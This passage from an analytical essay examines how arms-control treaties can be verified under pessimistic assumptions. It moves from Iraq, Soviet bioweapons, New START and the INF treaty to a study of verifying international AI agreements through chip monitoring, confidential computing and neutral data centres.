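Saddam also feared for his life. After Kamil's defection, the inspectors began to investigate how Iraq hid things, which led them to Saddam's palaces and the organisations that guarded him. Information about these would have been very useful to anyone planning a coup or an air strike, so the transparency-security tradeoff applied to him personally. This explains why he obstructed the inspectors most fiercely when he had least to hide, and fits well with his despair about sanctions.

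Saddam misjudged the Americans too. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) reports that he thought the United States must know the true state of his weapons. *The CIA misread Saddam*, in The Vindicator, reports that he believed the CIA was far better at spying than it was. So he had little idea how guilty his behaviour made him look.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

An analyst who had assumed a skilled deceiver would have been right about Soviet biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but provided for no inspections, and it then secretly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Western governments had suspicions but did not understand the programme's scale until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain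 in 1989.

They had one strong clue. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that tainted meat would not have produced.

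This doesn't mean governments should believe every such accusation. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Samples of the yellow spots were mostly pollen, and Meselson and other scientists concluded that the spots were bee droppings.

Soviet officials also assumed the worst about the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled that he and his colleagues took it for granted that the Americans were lying. Their mistake helped them justify a very large violation of the treaty.

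### What the mixed record supports

Readers cannot correct worst-case estimates by applying a standard discount. Halving the forecast of 500 ICBMs for 1961 would still have left it more than sixty times too high, and the same discount would have made the forecasts of the later 1960s less accurate.

Analysts tended to overcorrect for their previous mistake. After overestimating Soviet missile numbers in the "missile gap", they forecast too few missiles in the 1960s, and then too much Soviet progress. After missing Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, they reported one in 2002 that did not exist. These few episodes do not establish a general rule, but they are a reason to ask which past failure an estimator is trying not to repeat.

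Estimates were much more accurate when they depended on things analysts could count. Wohlstetter found that forecasts of how many launchers already under construction would be finished by a given date were, on average, within about 3 per cent of the true number. The large errors came from guesses about what the other government wanted or was hiding. Analysts who have to make such guesses can at least decide in advance what evidence would lower their estimate. Satellite photographs of empty countryside eventually lowered the Air Force's 1961 estimate. The analysts who studied Iraq's aluminium tubes had set no such test, because they would have treated either a confession or a denial as evidence for the same conclusion.

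## Can bad political conditions be assumed without deciding the answer in advance?

Intelligence analysts made some of their worst errors when they guessed what another government wanted, so anyone testing a treaty has good reason to be pessimistic about politics. But an analyst can't be pessimistic about politics in the same way as about equipment. She can assume that the inspectors' instruments miss half the dummy canisters and still calculate that B has a 0.41 chance of catching A. But if she assumes that A and B don't want a treaty, she rules out the treaty without learning whether inspectors could check it.

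One way to avoid deciding the answer in advance is to assume that both governments would accept a treaty that served their interests, and to treat their hostility as a limit on what the treaty can contain.

| Political condition | Limit on the canister treaty |
|---|---|
| A restricts access | Inspectors may open only five canisters a year |
| A guards its weapon designs | Instruments may show only whether a canister holds plutonium |
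| Neither side trusts the other's equipment | Both sides must be able to examine every instrument |
| B's government reacts slowly | An alarm must come six months before A could finish a bomb |

The analyst can tighten any of these limits and see when the treaty fails.

Real negotiators work with similar limits. Mayhew and colleagues explain that inspection rules tend to forbid whatever they don't explicitly allow, because each side has secrets to protect. A detector that measures a warhead's radiation could reveal how the warhead works, so engineers have developed *information barriers*, which process the measurement inside the device and show the inspector only whether the object has the agreed properties. The owner needs to know that the device isn't leaking secrets, and the inspector needs to know that its answer is correct. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system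 for plutonium between 1996 and 2002, but they never settled how inspectors would authenticate the equipment, and no treaty has yet used an information barrier to identify warheads.

An analyst who assumes that both governments are willing is making a favourable assumption and should say so. Willingness doesn't require much goodwill. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue that states often negotiate without trusting each other to comply, but that each needs to think the other sees some benefit in a deal.

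### Too little inspection and too much

States can be willing to make a deal under some conditions and not others. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) mathematically models two rival states that would both save something by avoiding an arms race or a war. The model doesn't assume trust, because each state will break a deal whenever it benefits from doing so. A deal lasts only if it meets two requirements.

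The *transparency requirement* is that the Verifier must be likely enough to notice cheating. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the Prover will comply if

$$[\lambda + p(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that secret arming succeeds before the next check, $p$ is the detection probability, $G$ is how much better off the Prover would be if it succeeded than if the Verifier caught it, and $k$ is the cost of arming. $S$ is what the deal saves the two states together, so it is the most the Verifier can offer the Prover for complying. The left side is what the Prover expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. The Prover loses its reward if the arming succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the arming fails and the Verifier detects the attempt.

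Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1, $G$ is 60 and $k$ is 1, so the Prover expects to gain 5 by cheating. If the deal saves 10, a detection probability of 0.44 keeps the Prover honest. If it saves only 6, the detection probability must be 0.81, and if it saves 4, even certain detection isn't enough. So the analyst can look for the break-even level of willingness to make a deal, instead of assuming that governments either want one or don't.

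The *security requirement* comes from the transparency-security tradeoff and limits how much the inspectors may learn. Let $W(p)$ be what the Verifier could get by attacking after inspections that give it a detection probability of $p$, and let $E$ be what the Prover could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. In simplified form, the requirement is

$$W(p) + E \le V,$$

where $V$ is the total value that the two states share under the deal. If the left side is larger, no way of dividing the benefits will satisfy both.

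Suppose that $V$ is 100 and $E$ is 40, so $W(p)$ can't exceed 60. Satellites alone give the Verifier a detection probability of 0.2, and an attack is then worth 50. If each further 0.1 of detection probability makes an attack worth 2 more, the Prover can safely allow up to 0.7. The treaty needs only 0.44, so any detection probability from 0.44 to 0.7 would allow a deal. But if each 0.1 adds 5, the safe limit is 0.4. Inspections that gave a detection probability of 0.42 would then reveal too little to reassure the Verifier and too much for the Prover to be safe.

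Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections reveal nothing of military use, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This is because a Verifier who immediately sees the Prover arming is no worse off than it would have been without a deal. The result assumes that the Verifier responds to what it sees and that checks are frequent enough that the Prover can't get far between them. Checking ten times as often would make the deal that saves only 4 workable.

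### Why distrust makes both requirements harder

Poor instruments mainly make it harder to meet the transparency requirement. Distrust affects both requirements. B wants more inspections because it suspects A of cheating, and A allows fewer because it suspects B of planning an attack. Chayes (2021), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, writes that a would-be violator needs deterring while a complying state needs reassurance. An analyst who assumes a determined cheater but forgets that the cheater also fears attack will tend to recommend inspections that no government would accept.

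Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report warning that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide things but would also disclose more American secrets. The report recommended limiting inspections, even though they were the only way to be sure that the Soviets complied.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise. Inspectors watched reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but the deal did not give them easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman answer critics of this gap by arguing that access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, which might have made a fully transparent deal impossible. The critics were right that there was a gap, but the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 makes fear of such an attack look reasonable.

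An international inspectorate can ease the problem by telling the Verifier only whether the Prover is complying. But the Verifier has to trust the inspectorate to report violations, and the Prover has to trust it to keep secrets. Iraq had reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets, since the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams there.

### Britain's empty cupboard

Coe and Vaynman tested their model on Iraq, the Cold War, and the arms talks between the world wars. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors because conscripts and aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military use.

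Inspection itself was not new. After the First World War, the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament, and even the French admitted that this had worked. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes numerous secret German violations in the 1920s, only some of which were discovered, so the French assessment was generous. But the supervision did help to keep the German army small.

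Britain refused such inspections itself, largely because it was weak. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little that promise was worth.

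The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Because a severe transparency-security tradeoff sometimes arose in all three, Coe and Vaynman infer that it is common enough to have caused a substantial share of all failures to control arms. They may be right, but three cases are a small sample, and it is easy to find officials who worried about secrets.

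Comparing similar negotiations that ended differently is more informative. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964, but they agreed on similar limits in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count launchers without inspectors. This fits the model well, although a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviets with far fewer missiles than the Americans, which gave them another reason to refuse.

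### What happens after detection?

The Verifier in Coe and Vaynman's model punishes any violation it detects if it benefits from doing so. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, doubted that real governments would be so reliable. In a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection won't deter a violator unless he also fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. He developed the point in a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, "After Detection – What?"

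*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's reasons for pessimism. People around the world soon forget a violation. The injured country may put other policies ahead of punishing a past violation. It may also take only *restorative* measures, which return the military balance to what it was before the treaty. A cheater can then hope to gain an advantage while risking only a return to that balance.

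The earlier break-even rule for deterrence shows why Iklé was right about this. A complies if $pL > (1-p)g$, where $p$ is the probability of detection, $g$ is A's gain from successful cheating and $L$ is its loss if caught. Restorative measures remove the gain but impose no further loss, so $L$ is zero and A can expect to gain from cheating whenever $p$ is below 1.

Deterrence also weakens if B's government might not respond to a violation it has detected. Let $q$ be the chance that it does respond. If A keeps its gain whenever B does nothing, the $p$ in the rule becomes $pq$. When A needs five canisters and B tests twenty, $p$ is 0.68. If B always responds, a loss about half as large as the gain is enough to deter A. If B responds only one time in four, the loss has to be nearly five times the gain. At that response rate, the loss would still have to be three times the gain even if B detected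 every violation.

Iklé therefore wanted punitive measures that would leave the violator worse off than before the treaty. To impose them, the injured country must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race. Roberts adds that a treaty with many members may have few that are willing to enforce it. For example, Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's compliance.

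Koch and colleagues examined four proven cases of violation: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme. The threat of a response did not prevent any of the violations. Only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended both peacefully and successfully, after the United States had insisted for more than six years that the Soviets dismantle the radar. By 1927, Britain and France were tired of enforcing Germany's obligations, and when Hitler openly renounced the limits in 1935, they only protested.

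A study that looks only at violations can't show how often fear of punishment prevents them. Koch and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that arms agreements nobody violated are rare. That is a fair point about agreements, but a government that broke one rule may still have kept others because it feared the response. Their evidence is better on what governments do after a violation is detected. In three of the cases, the violator generally cared more about getting away with it than the enforcers cared about stopping it.

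The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published that study, complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. This complaint is plausible, because tolerating every breach weakens deterrence. Egel and Vaynman think some patience is wise, which is also plausible, because a government that leaves a treaty at the first breach loses its inspectors and the information the treaty provides. The United States found flights under the Open Skies Treaty very useful during the Ukraine crisis of 2014, despite doubts about Russian compliance.

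### When the checking works and the treaty fails

Iklé worried that the injured party would do too little. In May 2018 the United States left the Iran deal even though inspectors reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. President Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Better inspections could not have answered those objections. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them.

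The deal included a "snapback" clause, which allowed the other parties to restore sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. The clause did nothing to stop the United States from leaving. An analyst who made harsh assumptions about Iranian cheating could have correctly concluded that the deal was checkable without considering that the Verifier might leave.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its inspections stopped well before the treaty ended. They were halted in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data, but both sides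 said they were still keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Satellites could still count silos and submarines, but counting the warheads on a particular missile was much harder without inspectors.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part (AP's *Kremlin says Russia and US agree that quick nuclear arms are talks needed* (2026)). Trump also said New START was being "grossly violated", but his officials put more emphasis on its failure to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons.

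Six months later there was still no dialogue on a replacement, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). Inspectors cannot check compliance with this shared aim.

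### How the superpowers came to accept inspectors

Hostile governments sometimes let inspectors in. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, satellites could not count the missiles reliably, because their launchers could move at night. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet government refused, believing the Americans wanted to study its weapons. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

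In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for access to only one missile factory. It made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which the treaty would allow. The first stages of the two missiles looked the same, and opening every container would have revealed the SS-25's design. American engineers therefore devised a scanner for the factory gate that could tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage. The United States knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations, but it judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

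Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. They concluded that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Inspectors who discovered these would embarrass the army but hardly help the United States in a war.

The INF Treaty is good evidence that deep distrust doesn't rule out intrusive inspection. Egel and Vaynman point out that the two governments signed it while Soviet violations of earlier agreements, including the Krasnoyarsk radar, were still unresolved. But political conditions were not the worst possible, because Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was unusually keen on arms agreements. Political upheaval may not even be an adverse condition. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or by social unrest can make an agreement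 possible.

An analyst in 1983 who treated the Soviet refusal as final would have concluded that nobody could verify a ban on these missiles. That conclusion would have been right only if verification required inspections anytime and anywhere. If she had assumed that the Soviets would open one factory but protect the SS-25's design, she could have asked whether any instrument would still distinguish the two missiles. Late that year, after the first talks had broken off, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor the gates of a missile factory, and Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site.

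## Does AI verification still look possible under pessimistic assumptions?

Harack and colleagues assume that governments will guard their AI systems closely, and look for checks that would still work. American engineers did something similar when they found a way to tell two Soviet missiles apart without seeing the secret design of either.

Harack and colleagues' 2025 study explicitly assumes that developers can train large AI models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to regulate in detail. Harack and colleagues want their proposals to work even if all of these pessimistic assumptions are true, and they expect the proposals to work in easier conditions too.

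The test is qualitative. The 27 authors rated each kind of agreement based on published research and informal conversations across several fields, and they did not calculate detection probabilities. Readers can therefore see whether a treaty passes, but not by how much.

### Why inspectors would check chips

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to make an AI model. The data are the text, images and other material the model learns from, and the algorithms are the code that does the learning. Compute means the specialised chips and the calculations done on them. During *training*, the chips adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called *parameters*. Developers also need compute for *inference*, which means running the finished model.

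Data and algorithms are hard to control because people can copy them, and a state would struggle to prove that it had kept no copy. Chips are easier to control because inspectors can count them and few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Every chip a state accounts for leaves it with fewer for a secret project.

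But counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. A satellite picture can show roughly how big a data centre is, but the same chips could be training a model to design medicines or one to design weapons. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that satellites and spies could not reliably verify compliance with AI rules without the Prover's help.

They are still more hopeful about verifying AI than about verifying cyberweapons. Creating a cyberweapon may take a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, whereas in 2025 they estimated that training even a moderately important AI system cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

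### Training one model at many sites

Harack and colleagues assume that a developer can spread the training of a powerful model over many data centres, including small ones, which would make inspection harder than if it all had to happen in one enormous building. Their main reason is that if verification works under this assumption, it should also work under easier ones. They add that Google had already trained a Gemini model across several data centres, and that other researchers' calculations made it hard to rule out efficient training of this kind.

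Under this assumption, a treaty must monitor more than the largest sites. The Verifier also loses a clue, because a state no longer has to build one huge data centre that would reveal its plans. A developer could disguise a training run as a thousand small jobs. Harack and colleagues reply that testing some small jobs at random would catch a major attempt.

The canister arithmetic supports them, as long as inspectors can recognise what they find. If a run is split into a thousand jobs and inspectors test one job in a hundred, their chance of missing every piece is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if they recognise only one in a hundred of the pieces they test, they will miss the whole run about nine times in ten.

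Splitting a training run is difficult because the chips normally exchange updates to the model after every batch of data. At typical home upload speeds, training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

A method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, needs far less communication. Each of $R$ sites starts with the same model, $\theta$, and trains its own copy, $\theta_r$, for many steps. The sites then share their changes. In a simple version, they calculate the next model as

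$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \times \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\theta - \theta_r).$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a refinement of this method to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They shared their changes to the model after every 30 steps, sending only the 64 largest out of every 4,096. The chips trained for 20 minutes, then waited about 70 seconds for the exchange, so they were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a much smaller model, was 82.1 per cent.

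Even when the chips stay busy, training can be inefficient because the separate copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a training run across eight sites has the same effect as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. A rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6.

Later results suggest that the penalty may be smaller when training is split between only a few sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) divided the training of models with up to 9 billion parameters between eight groups of chips, using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The models did about as well as conventionally trained ones. In one comparison, the distributed model averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests and the conventional one 70.1 per cent, although such tests can miss small losses in performance.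 Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, using bandwidth that existing internet connections between data centres could roughly provide.

It is harder to say how good the much larger Covenant-72B is for its cost. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored higher than Meta's Llama-2-70B on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 per cent against 65.6) but lower on a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). They acknowledge that the models differed in their data and training methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that clear measurements of the costs at larger scales are still missing.

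Covenant-72B is no longer the largest model trained this way. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports a training run for a 100-billion-parameter model at about 65 per cent of the speed of centralised training, which is a substantial slowdown. The outlet promotes cryptocurrency projects like the one behind the run.

All these runs are tiny compared with those of the leading companies. By a common rule of thumb, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had been growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for the leading models, but doubted that these runs would catch up this decade, mainly because volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips. That reason is less reassuring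 about a government, which could use its own chips and lay its own cables.

With dedicated cables, the penalty for splitting a training run across sites could be very small. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run at 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The run would take at most 5 per cent longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of building the data centres. But these would be large data centres, each using at least 300 megawatts. The assumption therefore looks ordinary for a few dozen large sites but still extreme for thousands of small ones.

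### Faster algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer make an equally capable model with less compute. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve quickly, because a treaty that assumed they would stay the same could soon be useless. They also cite evidence of fast progress, including a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

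At that rate, a treaty could not rely for long on a fixed limit on compute. After five years, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed about 180 times as much compute when the treaty began. Exempting weaker chips permanently would also be risky. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect monitoring system that covers 80 per cent of a state's hardware, and say that whether the rest matters depends on the political reasons for the agreement. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, then after about 19 months the unmonitored fifth could train a model that would have needed all of the state's hardware at the start.

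Better algorithms would also help a cheater make up for the extra compute needed to split up a run. They would offset an increase by a factor of 1.5 in about five months, and by a factor of 6 in about 21 months.

By late 2026, fast progress looks like an ordinary assumption. Harack and colleagues expected AI to take over more of the human work behind new models, and it now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Methods are also improving. As a small example, each exchange took far less time for Covenant-72B than for INTELLECT-1, a model about one-seventh the size.

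The assumption is weak because it doesn't specify how fast "rapid" is. Like the doubled breakdown rate in the CLOUT study, it may not reach a real boundary. If algorithms improved so much that a few gaming computers could train a dangerous model, checking data centres would not prevent it. Harack and colleagues recognise that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to cover consumer chips or limit what they can do. A break-even analysis would help by comparing the compute needed for a dangerous model with the compute available in all unmonitored hardware.

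### Secret uses of AI

Companies drove most AI progress up to 2025, and most proposals for governing AI dealt with civilian uses. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI too. They reason that a verification method that protects military secrets can probably protect commercial and personal ones.

Pessimistic assumptions rule out several simple kinds of inspection. A government will not let foreign inspectors read the code of its military models, or tell them where all its military chips are, because an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Interviews with staff would not be enough, since a government could give the forbidden work only to people it trusted.

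The assumption was hardly pessimistic even when the study appeared. By July 2025, the US Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Assuming that a treaty will regulate these secret uses in detail is much more demanding. Harack and colleagues make this assumption so that they have to address the tradeoff between transparency and security, which a military exemption would let them avoid. They also argue that security fears may be the reason governments negotiate, as happened with nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

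This looks extreme as a forecast. Harack and colleagues expect governments to be wary of detailed rules about how they use weapons. They also acknowledge that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute.

Including military uses makes a treaty harder to negotiate, but it can make the treaty easier to check. If two states, A and B, agree that nobody may train a certain kind of dangerous model but exempt their armies, A could train the model in a military data centre and B would have no right to inspect it. So if the aim is to stop anyone from making the model, assuming an exemption is more pessimistic about detection, while assuming that the treaty covers military uses is more pessimistic only about secrecy.

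### Checking a calculation without seeing it

Ideally, A could keep a calculation secret and still prove exactly what the calculation was. No known system achieves this, but Harack and colleagues describe two ways to come close. Both follow the same steps. Suppose A has promised not to train models on data about making biological weapons.

1. Inspectors from A and B examine the equipment in A's data centre, then monitor it so that nobody can secretly change it.
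2. While A trains a model, trusted hardware calculates *cryptographic commitments* to the code, the data and the model, and sends them to B. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or find a different file that matches it.
3. A sends the files, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected and guard together.
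4. A computer there recalculates the commitments. If they match the ones B already has, A has supplied the same files that it used in training.
5. The computer runs B's secret tests on the files, tells both states the result, and deletes A's data.

Both small and large data centres send commitments, so A cannot escape the checks just by splitting up a training run. The neutral computer could also look for signs that work at several sites belonged to the same model. The tests examine the code, data and model instead of estimating what A did from its electricity use. B can therefore enforce rules about what a model contains or can do, and these rules remain useful when algorithms improve. B sees only commitments and test results, so A can submit a military model without revealing it.

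The two schemes differ in the hardware that makes the commitments. One uses *confidential computing*, which lets a chip work on data that outsiders cannot read and prove to them which program it is running. Nvidia's H100 and some other AI chips already have this feature, so states could introduce the scheme fairly quickly. But Harack and colleagues warn that a state with physical access to a chip might defeat the protection, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring the equipment. Detailed readings of a chip's power use can also leak data, even when confidential computing is on.

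The other scheme puts recorders in the network that connects the chips. A keeps a full record of the traffic, and B receives only the commitments. Neither state can fully inspect an advanced AI chip without destroying it, but recorders might need only older, simpler chips that the two states could inspect or make together. Harack and colleagues think some hardware of this kind could be ready after several months of focused work. They are less sure how long it would take to install network recorders on a large scale, or what the recorders would cost.

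The recorders could not log everything, because chips that work closely together exchange enormous amounts of data. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest recording only what enters and leaves each *pod*, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips.

One proposal is to use both schemes at once, so that a cheater would have to defeat two kinds of hardware. But this would provide less protection than two fully independent systems, because both schemes send their results to the same sort of neutral data centre. If either state could steal files there or tamper with the tests, it could undermine both schemes.

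The security of a neutral data centre is a serious weakness. Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly start at once, but that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. In 2025, no civilian AI data centre was believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. They call the question of whether anyone can build the neutral centre a major crux for AI verification. A centre that only runs tests would be easier to protect than an ordinary one, because it could stay largely or wholly disconnected from outside networks.

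If the automated tests were inconclusive, human assessors could study the files inside the centre and report only whether A had complied. Unlike a computer's memory, theirs can't be wiped, so in an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations but might be worth keeping in reserve.

Armies that want to hide their chips would need a further measure, and Harack and colleagues suggest putting small data centres in shipping containers. Both states would inspect and seal a container, and A would then move it to a secret place while B continued to receive commitments and readings from sensors that detect tampering. B might locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and timing the sensors' reaction. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder, but Harack and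 colleagues describe the whole idea as highly speculative.

The schemes also cannot by themselves check a calculation that uses outside tools such as the internet. A model could use those tools to send or receive forbidden data. This gap matters more than it did in 2025, now that many AI systems work as agents that browse the web and use other software.

### When a pessimistic assumption helps the inspectors

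Efficient training across many sites is harder to verify by satellite or with inspectors who can visit only a few places. But it makes the network recorders easier to design. If pods can train a model together while exchanging very little data, slow recorders made from simple chips can keep up with the traffic. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that efficient distributed training would allow a good deal of freedom in designing the network.

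The network scheme might do worse if the assumption that distributed training is efficient is wrong, even with the other three assumptions unchanged. The pods would have to exchange far more data, so the recorders would either slow down the training or need advanced chips that neither state can fully inspect.

The overall conclusion could still hold, because A would have to train its large models in big clusters, which satellites could find more easily, and confidential computing would still work without recorders. But this is a new argument for a different case, and it doesn't follow from the claim that a plan that works under the harshest assumptions will also work under milder ones.

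Similarly, a verification system that suits military AI could be secure enough for commercial AI but too slow or expensive. A method that protects an army's secrets should be able to protect a company's, but a company may have millions of customers using its models. Harack and colleagues accept that checking inference as it happens may be infeasible on a large scale.

Physical inspection is also hard to scale. The world already had millions of specialised AI chips in 2025, and Harack and colleagues say nobody could inspect them all frequently. They would use inspectors mainly to check equipment at the start, oversee repairs, and make random or challenge visits.

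### Which agreements pass

Harack and colleagues take an example from each of five families of agreement, and two from the family that regulates AI. They rate how verifiable each would have been in 2025 and how verifiable it would be after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
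| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work towards a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for calculations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements in the first three rows depend little on the new schemes. The "political limits" mean that the state sending AI knowledge or chips must be willing to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them. Governments have long faced the same difficulty when sharing nuclear technology for civilian use. Pooling resources is easier to check, because states usually set up shared institutions so that members can see how the resources are used.

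The most important result is that the rating for rules about data centres changes from "no" to "yes". Such rules would cover both training models and using them, as long as both happen in data centres. "Probably" would be a fairer rating than "yes", because Harack and colleagues write elsewhere of "cautious optimism" that at least one of their technical approaches will work, and the neutral data centre still has unsolved security problems.

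Rules for AI-enabled weapons are hard to verify for technical and political reasons. Weapons move around, their owners want to hide their locations, and an inspector who learned in detail how a weapon behaved could help an enemy defeat it. Five years of work would raise the rating for verifiability only from "very limited" to "limited".

This is only weak evidence that no agreement on AI weapons could work, because Harack and colleagues considered detailed rules for how such weapons behave. A simpler agreement might need much less information.

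They also prefer agreements on the sources of military power, such as coal and steel, to agreements on finished weapons, such as tanks. For AI, that would mean regulating model training. In one arrangement they sketch, two states would train their models only in large data centres at known locations, but could run the finished models in hidden containers. A state that left the agreement would risk an attack on the data centres it needed to train new models. Its hidden containers would probably survive a first strike, so its rival would have less reason to launch one.

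## Which favourable assumptions does the AI result still rest on?

Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about distributed training, algorithms, military secrecy and how much a treaty would cover, but their conclusion that compliance with data-centre rules could be checked still depends on several favourable ones. Governments have to want the checks and spend years building the tools for them. Inspectors have to be able to examine the chips and keep watching them. The neutral data centre has to withstand state-backed hackers, and both sides have to know roughly how many chips exist.

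### Governments that become willing in time

Harack and colleagues acknowledge that without political will, the rating for data-centre rules would stay at "no", as it was in 2025. That wouldn't make their conclusion false, because it is about what five years of serious effort could achieve, but nobody could use it.

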